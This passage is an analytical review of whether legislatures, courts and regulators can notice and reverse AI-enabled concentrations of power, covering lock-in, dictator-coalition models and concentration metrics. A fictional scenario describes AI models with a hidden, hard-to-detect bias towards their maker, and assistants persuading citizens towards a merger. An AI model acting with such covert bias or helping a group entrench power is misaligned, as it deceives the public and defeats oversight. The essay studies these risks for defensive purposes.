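# Can Institutions Understand and Correct AI-Enabled Concentrations of Power in Time?

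## What institutions are being asked to notice and correct

In an AI-enabled concentration of power, fewer people make a growing share of the important decisions, and fewer others can refuse or overrule them. AI makes this possible, or much easier, by doing work that used to need the cooperation of many people. The people making the decisions might be a company's executives, a head of government and a circle of loyalists, or a committee that draws on both.

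Power is already unequal. *Extreme power concentration* (2025), Rose Hadshar's overview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But more than two billion live in electoral democracies, and the revenue of the largest company, Walmart, is only about 0.6% of world output. Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, which studies very fast AI progress, worries about a far more extreme concentration, in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. The question is whether legislatures, courts, regulators and voters could see such a shift coming and undo it while they still can.

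### Concentration, correction, entrenchment and lock-in

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), Stead and Hobbs draw on the sociologist Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They call a concentration of power extreme when AI lets one actor or a small group gain enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the result.

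Because the definition includes irreversibility, a case would fully meet it only once it was too late to act. Institutions need words for the earlier stages, so it helps to distinguish three terms.

A correction is a change that an institution imposes and that reduces or reverses a concentration of power. A warning does not count, and neither does a damning report. Entrenchment is the state in which people can still undo the concentration, but at a high and rising cost. Lock-in is the state in which no one outside the ruling group has a realistic means of undoing it. (Stead and Hobbs use "structural entrenchment" for something close to lock-in, which can confuse.)

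*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of how countries keep control over the AI they depend on, gives an everyday example of entrenchment. A public service that wants to leave its cloud provider may have to rewrite its applications, move large datasets, replace its identity and monitoring systems, and retrain its staff. The state keeps its legal authority over the service but has no practical way to switch providers without disrupting it.

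Auditors and the press can find and publish facts, but they cannot impose a change. Legislatures, courts and regulators can impose one, and voters can do so at intervals by removing a government. Officials and soldiers who can refuse an order also belong among these institutions, although refusal is not formally one of their functions.

*Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of research notes that grew out of exchanges with the researcher Nora Ammann, sorts checks on power by how they work. Law and elections are formal checks. Hard-power checks exist because money and military force are somewhat spread out, so other powerful actors can push back. Soft checks depend on access to information and on the truth often being more convincing than lies. The notes add that eroding one check makes the others much easier to erode. For example, a court ruling does less to restrain someone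 who controls both the army and the news. An institution that looks sound on paper may therefore already be weak because another check it relied on is gone.

### Three routes

Hadshar describes three ways in which AI could concentrate power.

A power grab is a deliberate and illegitimate seizure of control over an institution. For example, a head of state might push developers to train the army's AI systems to obey the head of state personally, and later use those systems to cancel an election.

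Economic forces can concentrate power without anyone seizing it. Governments today have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, since healthy and contented people work more, pay more tax and rebel less. If AI companies came to supply most of a government's revenue, that reason would disappear, and the government would need to keep the companies happy instead.

Epistemic interference is anything, deliberate or not, that weakens people's ability to see what is happening and coordinate a response. Suppose two AI companies want to merge, and citizens ask their AI assistants whether that is a good idea. The assistants, which run on the two companies' models, argue persuasively for the merger. Someone may have trained them to do so, or the companies may have taken no care to prevent it.

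The merger comes from a fictional scenario in the 80,000 Hours profile, and the rest of the story shows how the routes reinforce one another. In 2029 a company called Apex automates AI research and sets off an intelligence explosion, in which AI progresses very fast because AI systems do the research. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a classified council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and a rival 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, predict collapse if the president goes ahead, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could seize the council outright but don't need to.

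It is hard to say when in this story a court would have had a case. The models have a hidden bias towards Apex, but its technical traces are too faint for weaker models to detect. An institution that waits for a coup would find nothing to correct, because most of the other steps look like ordinary politics: an emergency programme, a supplier with good connections, a merger that went through because of favourable forecasts.

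Researchers disagree about which route matters most. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours in an interview that her Forethought colleague Tom Davidson sees power grabs as more central than she does, while she gives more weight to money and to people's ability to understand events. Epistemic interference is the least studied of the three. In *New 80k problem profile*, a post announcing the profile, Hadshar said she had found surprisingly little analysis of how it would happen in practice. She suggested that it might have an early point of no return, because people who can no longer make sense of events will probably lose the other contests too.

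### Why today's checks depend on other people

All three routes rest on the claim that, until now, anyone who wanted to do something very large needed a great many other people to go along with it. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Repression takes labour as well. Page (2026) reports in *AI and democracy* that the Stasi, East Germany's political police, had around 90,000 employees and roughly 190,000 informants towards the end to watch some 16 million people, or about one watcher for every 60 inhabitants.

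Each of those people could have refused, leaked, stalled or done the job badly. The essay *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* applies the point to coups. Democracies prevent them through shared ideas of who rules legitimately, veto points spread across many offices, and professional norms. These safeguards all depend on the plotter needing many people to cooperate. Stead and Hobbs extend the argument to the top of the hierarchy, where heads of state have needed generals and senior officials, and chief executives have needed boards. Ordinary people have also had leverage through their work, spending and military service.

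Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the most general version of the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that states and economies have reliably served human interests only because those systems needed human participation to thrive. They worry about influence passing to AI systems themselves as well as to a few humans, but the mechanism is much the same.

AI labour could remove the need for human cooperation. Today, a billionaire who wants more done must find people with the right skills who are willing to do it, and organisations become unwieldy beyond a certain size. Hadshar expects none of these limits to hold for AI, because more money buys more computing power to run more copies. If AI also did the work of soldiers and tax officials, a strike or mass resignation would do little to hinder a ruler. Nobody designed this check and no constitution lists it, so it could disappear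 while every formal institution stayed in place.

Small groups have seized governments without AI. By Hadshar's account, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967. Such plotters needed very few helpers, but they needed everyone else to stand aside. So the check on seizing power has never depended only on how many people must help. It has worked best where people were able to refuse to go along and understood that the moment to do so had come.

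The other half of the argument concerns speed. Checks and balances developed over centuries, among people who think and act at human speed. An election every four years is a reasonable check on a government that needs four years to do serious damage. The important measure is response time, from the first visible sign of a problem to a remedy that takes effect, relative to the time the problem takes to become irreversible. Hadshar concedes that she would expect human institutions to respond in time if change continued at business-as-usual speeds, but she does not find those speeds plausible. She also thinks that some routes to concentrated power don't require great speed, such as a head of state slowly filling an army with personally loyal AI.

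These sources agree fairly closely, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the people writing about this problem form a small, connected group. Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people working on it. Stead and Hobbs thank her for comments on their draft, and the notes on checks and balances build on ideas from Ammann, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The argument itself rests on reasoning about what AI labour would do. It has some historical support, but nobody has yet observed a state that runs without its people.

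### The case that power will stay distributed

Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, pressed the obvious objection that almost nobody wants extreme concentration of power. The public would lose, and so would most of today's rich and powerful, who would sink to the level of everyone else. Every AI company that doubts it will come first has a reason to stop whichever one does. Institutions built to prevent tyranny add to the opposition, which then includes nearly everyone with any power to resist.

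Institutions may not need to act. Hadshar's profile lists several ways power might stay distributed by default. Important AI abilities could turn out to have a low ceiling. Automating AI research might speed it up only slightly, so that no developer could have an AI much better than its rivals' best. Ordinary regulation and taxation might spread the gains. And people who would like to seize power with AI may hesitate for fear that the AI will turn on them.

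AI could also strengthen the checks. Page describes an experiment in which around 3,000 people researched political questions, and those who used AI models became better at telling true information from false. They improved about as much as people who used an ordinary internet search, so this is evidence against AI making voters more gullible rather than evidence that it gives them a new ability. Brazil's *Operação Serenata de Amor*, which activists launched in 2016, is a more striking case. Its software searches parliamentarians' expense claims and flags suspicious ones for the public. Page adds that the models have to serve the citizens who use them, with little central influence from the companies that make them.

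In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a pseudonymous post that also ran in Forethought's newsletter, nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The figure assumes that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes that involve an AI company leader make up only about 8%, mainly because a company must get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. The numbers are gut estimates, partly run through a model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so the reasoning deserves more attention than the percentages. Most of the 23% involves a head of government, so on this view the government is both the institution best placed to correct a company and the most likely place for power to end up.

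Norway often comes up as a hopeful precedent, because it was already a rich democracy when the oil money arrived and it stayed one. The commenter who raised it under the *Sense-making* notes admitted that this is a sample of one. Hadshar replied that oil supplies something like 30% of Norway's revenue, against perhaps 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. She gave these figures off the cuff, but if the share is what matters, Norway is weak evidence about a state that gets nearly all its revenue from AI.

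Her answer to the wider objection is that people often fail to act on interests they share. Change may come too fast. War, unemployment or a dispute over rights for AI may take up everyone's attention. Elites may be unable to tell ordinary collusion from a permanent loss of their own position, and the winners may be rich enough to buy off potential opponents. Companies and governments are already racing for a lead that would leave most of them worse off if someone else won it. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) adds that AI systems keep getting bigger and more expensive, so the few who can afford them may capture all the value, and concentration could be the default path.

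Both sides have a point, but the shared-interest argument shows only that today's power-holders have a motive to protect their power. Hadshar herself grants that they will fight hard to keep what they have, provided they can tell what is going on. Supporters of the argument also need to show that institutions can help power-holders see what is happening and give them a working procedure for responding.

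### AI in December 2026

The time available depends on the pace of AI, which has picked up. In a November essay for Forethought (2026), James Tillman describes models that keep getting better at a task as their developer uses more computing power on it, far beyond what they used on any one task in training. Tillman thinks developers began to master this only within the past year. It probably speeds up the most impressive capabilities, such as work on famous mathematical problems or better AI algorithms, and makes dangerous ones much harder for testers to rule out. Outsiders mostly cannot see it, because they do not know how much computing power went into each training task. Frontier developers, the companies that build models at or near the highest level of capability, also run some models they have not released, a practice called internal deployment. The money has grown as well. When Anthropic,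 one of these companies, listed its shares on November 19, the stakes of its roughly 5,300 founders and staff about equalled the net worth of the poorest third of American households, according to Herbst (2026) in *Fourteen to One*. None of this amounts to extreme concentration. Hadshar told her interviewer that she would expect only moderate concentration, within the historical range, if AI stayed at the level it had then reached, but AI has advanced since.

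### From noticing to correcting

Tran's review offers a useful list of what a working procedure would include, although its subject is national control over technology rather than concentrated power. Tran proposes that institutions that can change course meet five conditions: they recognise and retain relevant knowledge, transmit it to other institutions, protect people who raise a serious challenge, authorise someone to make a correction, and preserve a feasible alternative to whatever they are correcting.

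Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer finds signs that a model intended for a defence ministry covertly favours its maker. Someone has to understand what the finding means and record it. The record has to reach a regulator or a legislature, and the engineer must be able to send it there without losing their career. A body with power over the contract must be required to respond and give reasons that others can review. The ministry also needs another system, or enough trained staff, to keep operating without the model.

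Tran uses two imaginary hospitals to show how a single gap can stop a correction. In one, an oversight committee can suspend an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way to run the service without it. In the other, switching would be easy, but no one has a duty to consider a well-founded complaint. An advisory panel also fails if its findings never reach the people who control the contract. A cancelled contract does not prove that the procedure works, because a budget cut could have caused the cancellation.

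The list is a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole. Tran built it from a purposeful selection of 72 sources, half of them conceptual or theoretical, and did not keep a full record of the searches, so no one can check what the selection left out. The list works well as a checklist of what has to be in place, but not as evidence of how often institutions succeed.

Dealing with concentrated power also requires some work that Tran's list leaves out. Before institutions can recognise a worrying fact, they need a view of what would count as irreversible and some measure of how concentrated power already is. They must then do the tasks on the list: obtain the facts, make sense of them, and apply a remedy, which is a different job when the target is a government rather than a company. Keeping alternatives open has to begin before anything goes wrong. The whole sequence also has to finish in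 time. Tran counts delay among the drawbacks of scrutiny, but none of the five conditions includes a deadline. A hospital can take two years to replace a supplier and still make the switch, but if a legislature takes that long to respond to a fast-growing capability lead, the remedy it agrees on may no longer work.

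## How to tell when a concentration of power can no longer be undone

An institution can set a deadline for undoing a concentration of power only if it knows when undoing it will no longer be possible. Whether the task can be left to the next parliament depends on how its difficulty changes over time.

Suppose a finance ministry hires an AI company to run tax collection, and the contract has a fixed fee for leaving early. The fee may be enormous, but it will be the same next year, so parliament loses little by taking time to decide. This is only a costly reversal. Now suppose the ministry dismisses its tax inspectors and loses their knowledge of how to do the work. Leaving becomes more expensive every year, so the arrangement is now entrenched. If the company's systems later run the police and pay the soldiers too, a vote to cancel the contract might have no effect unless the company chose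 to carry it out. The arrangement would then be locked in, even though parliament still met and voted.

Other writers use "lock-in" both more loosely and more strictly. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) applies it to any choice that becomes difficult to reverse, such as a railway gauge. But the United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before its Civil War and ended up with one standard, so its gauges were entrenched at most. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman use a stricter definition in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They count a feature of the world as locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run, as with human extinction. They avoid asking who is able to change what, because it is hard to say what options an AI has if someone built it to dislike a change. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence*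 (Forethought, 2025) raises the related worry that rulers may be able to change course but never do so.

Correction depends on whether outsiders could force a change. If only a dictator can decide to give up power, everyone else is locked out, even if he might hand it back one day. Voters can still change a constitution that AI protects against everything except them, however stable it is.

### How AI could make a regime last

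Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI would make extremely durable regimes technically feasible. They say little about whether anyone would want to build such a regime.

Such a regime would first have to preserve its goals. Written rules do this badly because they leave gaps. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a new technology. But an AI that had learned the founders' views in detail could rule on cases they never imagined, and digital copies of it need not degrade. Suppose each copy independently has a 1% chance of a particular error. A majority vote would let that error through about 0.03% of the time with three copies and about 0.001% with five. If the regime also kept copies in many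 places, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all.

The regime would then have to carry out its goals. Rulers today delegate to people, who also care about their own survival, status and families. An AI workforce could have fewer competing desires, and the regime could test it in thousands of simulated emergencies, including ones that tempt it to defect. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues accept this, but they think a dominant regime would face an easier version of the problem. It would need only human-level AI with roughly the right goals, and it could take its time because it could ban competing systems. If it suspected that its AI had changed over the years, it could restart the original version to judge the newer ones. MacAskill compares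 this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means.

Finally, the regime would have to prevent disruption. Assuming it already had uncontested military and economic dominance, it could build loyal AI systems that far outnumber everyone else, and use few resources to watch for anyone making weapons of mass destruction or organising a rival power. Keeping spare copies of these systems and supplies around the world would let it rebuild after a disaster.

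The three authors consider the first and last steps solid and the middle one less certain. However, the last step assumes that someone has already become dominant, and most people would want to know how that happens. The authors describe what a winner could do but say very little about how likely a company or a president is to win. On the other hand, their claim is much stronger than the one institutions need to worry about, because it concerns regimes that last for millions of years. Even a regime that lasted forty years would outlive the careers of nearly all the judges, officers and officials who knew how to run things differently.

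### What has brought regimes down before

Almost every past regime that hoped to last forever has failed. Finnveden and colleagues list four reasons for these failures and argue that AI could weaken each of them.

Foreigners have ended many regimes, including Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also weaken a regime just by being better off. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were so obviously richer and happier. AI would remove the threat from outsiders only indirectly, by helping one country or alliance dominate the rest or by making borders very hard to attack.

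Rulers also grow old and die, and their successors may want something else. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AI might speed up medicine enough to stop ageing, or a ruler might hand power to an AI that never ages. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could fill every seat in the Politburo and every post in the army with copies of his mind.

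New technology changes which values and groups do well. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Technology would stop causing such changes if there were nothing important left to invent. These changes could stop mattering long before that if one group were so far ahead that no invention could let a weak faction overtake it. But AI would make technology change faster, so a regime would first have to survive a much less stable period.

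The last reason is rebellion from within, which can succeed if the regime's supporters turn on it or stand aside, or if the rebels are strong enough to defeat them. Loyal AI soldiers and officials would rule out the first, and a large enough gap in power would rule out the second. This reason may be the most important of the four. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) reports that about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions, and that almost half involved the military. Automating the army would therefore remove one of the most common ways that dictatorships have changed leaders.

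Removing one of the things that can end a regime may prolong it only slightly. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. One would expect a small effect like this when several other causes can still end the regime. With invented numbers, if four independent causes each had a 5% chance of ending a regime in any year, it would last a little over five years on average. It would last seven years with one cause removed and twenty with three removed. If AI weakened all four at once, past experience with any one of them would be a poor guide to how long the regime would last.

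### How a short hold on power becomes a long one

A ruler would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to make it very likely that they stay for another 20, and use the 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If it is possible, a concentration of power may become irreversible well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

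The argument depends heavily on what "very" means here. Ten rounds of this doubling would add up to 10,230 years. But if each round has a 90% chance of success, the chance of getting through all ten is only about 35%, and it keeps falling towards zero with more rounds. For rule to last indefinitely, the chance of failure has to shrink from round to round. If it starts at 10% and halves each time, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. MacAskill therefore has to assume both that terms keep getting longer and that rulers get better at keeping power faster than new dangers arise.

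That would be hard to guarantee over millennia, but it matters much less over a lifetime. Even if its chance of surviving each round stays at 90%, a regime has roughly a 66% chance of surviving the first four rounds, which take 150 years.

During an intelligence explosion, rulers might want widespread surveillance for an ordinary reason, such as stopping people from making biological weapons, but the same surveillance would also protect the rulers. Finnveden and colleagues point out that much of the effort needed for stability may be required only once. Once a government has reorganised itself to continuously vet its essential AI systems, making the arrangement last ten times longer might take little more effort.

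The first ten years might also go by very quickly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the last century of events squeezed into a decade. In their scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. They expect technology to speed up much more than human thought or institutional timetables. If a parliament grants emergency powers for two years, which may seem short, the government could have enough time to use them to replace the people who would have to enforce the expiry date.

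### Why allies stop resisting

Even without AI, many dictators have escaped the control of the people who put them in power. *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik, 2009) models how this happens. A ruler governs with a coalition of allies, and no independent court can enforce the bargain between them. The ruler can take more than the agreed share, and the allies can threaten a coup to deter this. Because the allies see only part of what the ruler does, and the ruler can't make binding promises, the ruler can gradually take their power and end up ruling alone. Svolik distinguishes contested dictatorships, where the threat of a coup still restrains the ruler, from established ones, where it no longer does.

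An illustration with invented numbers makes the turning point clear. An ally gets 1 under shared rule, 0.4 under a dictator and 0 after a failed revolt. If a revolt would restore shared rule with probability *p*, it is worth

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

to the ally, who gets 0.4 by doing nothing. So revolt pays only if its chance of success is above 40%. At 45% the ruler has good reason to behave. Suppose the ruler then gains control of one more division of the army and the chance falls to 35%. Opposition stops, even though every ally preferred the old arrangement and still does. Nobody has changed their mind about the ruler, and from the outside it may look as if the allies have come round.

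A ruler can also raise the 40% threshold. If the allies get 0.6 under the dictatorship instead of 0.4, they need a 60% chance of success. If they still get 0.4 but the punishment for a failed revolt is worth −1, they need 70%. AI could help the ruler by making the army less dependent on people who might join a revolt, funding generous treatment of allies, and finding plotters.

Real allies face a harder problem, because the chance of success depends on how many of them join. In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009), each ally has slightly different private information about what a challenger is offering and has to guess what the others will do. Loyalty is also risky, because an ally who backs a ruler who then falls gets nothing. Each ally would also rather someone else took the risk of resisting.

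A small change in one person's power can determine whether the others can still remove them. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model in which any coalition can eliminate the remaining members if it has more power than they do. If four people have power 3, 4, 5 and 10, the three weaker ones have 12 between them and remove the strongest, much as the Soviet leadership removed the security chief Lavrentii Beria after Stalin died. If the strongest had 13 instead of 10, that person could remove all three of the others together.

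Formal institutions don't solve this on their own. Most dictatorships since 1950 have had a legislature or at least one political party. Boix and Svolik argue that such bodies help because regular meetings let allies check what the ruler is doing and avoid revolts based only on suspicion. But in their account, these bodies help only while a revolt is a credible threat, and the ruler abandons them once the balance of power tilts far enough in the ruler's favor. They find support for this in the history of the Soviet Politburo and in data on when dictatorships keep legislatures, although the data use indirect signs of the balance of power, such as how much a country depends on a few exports.

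Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) argue that an arrangement truly shares power only if the ruler stands to lose a lot by breaking it. By that test, a seat on a national AI council gives its holder very little power if the government can ignore them. These models leave out independent courts, so they describe a democracy only after its courts can no longer enforce their rulings. But much the same reasoning could apply to a company's board or a president's cabinet.

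### Losing influence when nobody seizes it

Svolik's model involves a ruler who could be overthrown, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of human influence that requires no ruler or plot. It happens as AI replaces the human participation that has kept economies and governments responsive. Economies depend heavily on this participation. Wages have made up about 60% of US output for more than a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. The need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers also helped push states to provide schools and extend political rights.

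Each replacement could be sensible in itself. A company replaces staff with AI because its competitors have done so. An army automates because a rival army might. Ministers ask an AI to draft laws because it does so faster and makes fewer mistakes. Crime may fall and services may improve. Elections continue, but the government has less to lose by ignoring the people who vote in them. (States that live off oil show a milder form of this, often called the resource curse.)

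Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the parts of society that still work to repair the others can shift the burden elsewhere. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can buy food again, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The remedy works if voters still control the state, but automation is weakening that control. Similarly, if the government regulates AI-generated media to protect public debate, it gains more say over what citizens hear about the government. Giving voters more direct power would help against an unresponsive state but would also leave the state more exposed to whatever is shaping voters' opinions.

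Such remedies may still work, but an institution can't judge them by looking only at the problem they were meant to solve. For example, a constitutional court can protect an income scheme only as long as the government is willing to obey the court.

It is also harder to say when this kind of change becomes irreversible. There may be no ruling group, and even the people nominally in charge may be unable to turn back because their country would fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues list where the tipping points are as an open research question.

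### Drifting goals, surviving rivals and public backlash

Even a regime run by AI might not be permanent, because the AI's goals could change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a system that runs a country has to keep learning, and that learning might shift its goals if they are mixed up with everything else it knows, as human goals seem to be. The concepts that define its goals could also change in meaning. To limit this drift, they suggest frequent resets, constant testing and votes among many copies of the system. As an extreme measure, a regime could ban the lines of thought that cause trouble, or halt technological progress altogether. The three researchers know of no convincing objection to total stability, but they admit that they can't rule out every source of drift.

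This is a good reason to doubt that a regime could keep its exact goals for a million years, but a weaker reason to hope that its hold on power would be corrected. If the regime's AI gradually abandoned the founders' aims, control would pass to the AI, or to whoever managed to reprogram it, rather than back to voters.

Surviving rivals are a more serious obstacle, because the argument about preventing disruption assumes dominance. If several great powers remain, each can invade, undercut or embarrass the others, and none can safely stop developing technology. MacAskill replies that a single country could still achieve lock-in within its own borders. If defence became much easier than attack, several such countries could coexist indefinitely. Past defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, have always been temporary, and the idea that AI would make one permanent is speculative. Still,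 rival powers do more to protect the world from a single ruler than to protect a country's citizens from their own ruler.

Jedlička objects that in Kulveit and colleagues' gradual account, every feedback loop makes matters worse and people hardly fight back, though historically they have. The Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, the Swing rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Countries also differ. The European Union, with its tradition of worker protection, might absorb the shock of AI quite differently from the United States or China. Fear of AI might even set off a political upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before the most advanced systems arrive.

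This is a fair criticism of a scenario that presents the loss of influence as global and permanent. It shows that the social mechanisms are underdeveloped, though not missing. Kulveit and colleagues do explain that protest might lose its force because the state would need fewer people and could predict unrest. Jedlička also concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual path for a long time before any revolt. The timing of the backlash therefore matters a great deal. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If people rebel while they are still needed, Jedlička's branching futures look much more likely than a smooth decline.

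### Signs that reversal is still possible

There is no tested set of indicators for when a concentration of power has become irreversible. Some obvious candidates, such as calm streets and a loyal cabinet, are misleading because they would be expected whether people were content or had concluded that resistance was hopeless. MacAskill thinks rulers could design AI citizens, and perhaps eventually human children, to like the regime, so approval might mean even less in the distant future. Regular elections are better evidence that power can still be taken away, but only if incumbents who lose still leave office.

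The arguments above suggest looking for the following:

- The ruling group has recently lost on something it cared about, and complied. A leader left office after an election, or a court cancelled an important contract and the company really did hand over the work. Obeying a ruling that costs nothing shows very little.
- Important orders still pass through people who could refuse them. One can ask how many soldiers, tax officials or engineers would have to walk out to stop a particular operation. It also matters who can change the instructions of the AI systems that do the rest, and whether a court or legislature could have them switched off without the leader's permission.
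- The leader's allies have money, troops or computing power that the leader can't cut off, and the bodies where they meet still meet on schedule. Since rulers tend to drop these bodies once the balance has tilted, a council that quietly stops meeting is a bad sign.
- The government still gets much of its revenue from its citizens' work, and would suffer if they stopped.
- People can see how others live, publish the comparison and leave. There is at least one competing country or supplier that the ruling group doesn't control.

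One or two of these could fail for innocent reasons, and a country may fall short on several and still recover, as some democracies have done after years of decline. The trend is more informative than the level, so an auditor could ask every year how long the tax office or an army unit would need before it could operate without its current AI supplier. If the answer rises from six months to five years, a government with a four-year term could not finish the change before its term ended, even if it started on its first day.

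## How to measure concentration of power from AI

There is no agreed measure of concentration of power from AI that auditors can use to compare one year with the next. They have to work with definitions of the worst outcome and with data that others collect for other purposes.

### Where "extreme" begins

The only rough quantity in Stead and Hobbs's definition is that a small group has to severely disempower a majority of people. They don't specify how small the group must be, or how an assessor would recognise severe disempowerment. The forecast by nonplus has a definite cut-off of fewer than 25 people in control of the future, but those people would be hard to count. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a scenario in which one company or country outgrows everyone else until it accounts for 99% of world production. A share that large would be easy to measure, but the measurement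 would come far too late to be useful.

Today's shares of world output are a better starting point. *AI might let a few people control everything* (Hadshar, 2025) points out that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. An assessor could treat 1% as a warning threshold for companies. A company that crossed it would not control the world, but it would have a larger share of world output than any company has today.

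Every AI developer's revenue is still below 1% of world output, since even Walmart, the largest company by revenue, is at about 0.6%. This is evidence against extreme concentration for now, but an assessor should track growth as well as size. Suppose a developer's revenue is 0.06% of world output, a tenth of Walmart's share. If it grew by 50% every quarter, it would pass 1% of today's world output in under two years. If it doubled every year, it would take a little over four years.

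Developers' headline revenue figures can also be hard to compare, because one developer may count sales through partners in full while another counts only its own cut. And if a developer pays a cloud company, which then pays the chip designer Nvidia, much of the same money appears as revenue three times. World output includes only the value that each company adds, so comparing it with the companies' combined revenue would overstate their share.

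### Market share

Competition authorities have a standard way to summarise how a market is divided, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. They square each company's percentage share and add up the results. For four companies with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10,

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal companies score 100. The US government's 2023 Merger Guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and presume that a merger is harmful if it leaves the market above that level and raises the index by more than 100. The imaginary market is already far above 1,800, and a merger of its two smallest companies would raise the index by another 400.

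Squaring gives extra weight to the biggest companies, which makes sense if the worry is that they will raise prices. It also means that the index can't be calculated from a combined share. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. If they held equal parts of two-thirds and many tiny companies held the rest, the index would be about 1,500, below the threshold. If one of them had 45% and the others 12% and 10%, it would be about 2,270. For AI chips, Nvidia's share alone, 83% of sales by value in early 2026, puts the index at about 6,900 or higher.

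None of this measures political power. Four ice cream makers with the same market shares would also score 3,000. If the four companies sold AI and a president gained the right to give orders to all of their chief executives, one person would decide what four people used to decide, but the index would stay at 3,000 as long as each company sold as much as before. It would also stay there if the company with 10% of sales won the contract to run the army's communications. Because the index is based on sales, it leaves out internal deployment, so a developer that kept its best model for itself might even appear to be losing power.

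Market shares also don't show ownership links between companies. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, argued in *Artificial Power* (2025) that the supposed challengers in AI had hardly changed who was in charge, since Microsoft backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backed Anthropic. If the 40% company in the example effectively controlled the 10% company, an assessor could count them as one company, which would raise the index to 3,800. But a minority stake or a cloud contract gives some influence without full control, and there is no obvious way to include partial influence in the calculation.

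### Computing power

Computing power is closely tied to what makes AI dangerous in the wrong hands, because it limits how many copies of a model someone can run. It also requires physical hardware, which is hard to hide, at least in large amounts.

Computing power is spread very unequally between countries. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all American, and their combined share of over two-thirds leaves less than a third for everyone else, including China. This suggests that computing power is concentrated in the United States, although it doesn't show how large the gap with China is, and some of the three companies' data centres are abroad. Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated, but in Taiwan. According to Stead and Hobbs, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced chips.

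A count of chips leaves out how well people use them. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who thinks a large part of the recent speed-up in AI research comes from getting more out of the same computing power. A company with a better algorithm could therefore pull ahead without buying more chips. Anyone counting chips also has to distinguish the owner of a data centre from the company that rents it and the government that can order it to shut down, because all three have some power over the same machines.

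### How far ahead is the leader?

One measure of concentration is how many months apart the leading developers are. Cotra (2026) notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, which is evidence against dominance by any one company.

An assessor should also measure the gap between the leader and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A small gap would suggest that power is more dispersed, though a small country that can download a model may lack the chips to run a million copies of it. The gap may vary by skill, and cybersecurity should be measured separately because it matters so much to anyone planning to seize or defend a government. Public comparisons cover only models that the public can use, so they understate the gap if the leader has a much better model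 it hasn't released.

Cotra, who works at METR, argues that a company's lead, measured in months, can become far more dangerous without getting any longer. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, the leader makes more progress each month, so a rival that is still three months behind has much less capable AI by comparison. At some point, neither human institutions nor other companies' AI could defend against the leader's systems, and the police and army would have to rely on the leader's own AI for protection against it.

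The arithmetic is simple if both companies follow the same path:

capability lead = index points gained per year × months behind ÷ 12.

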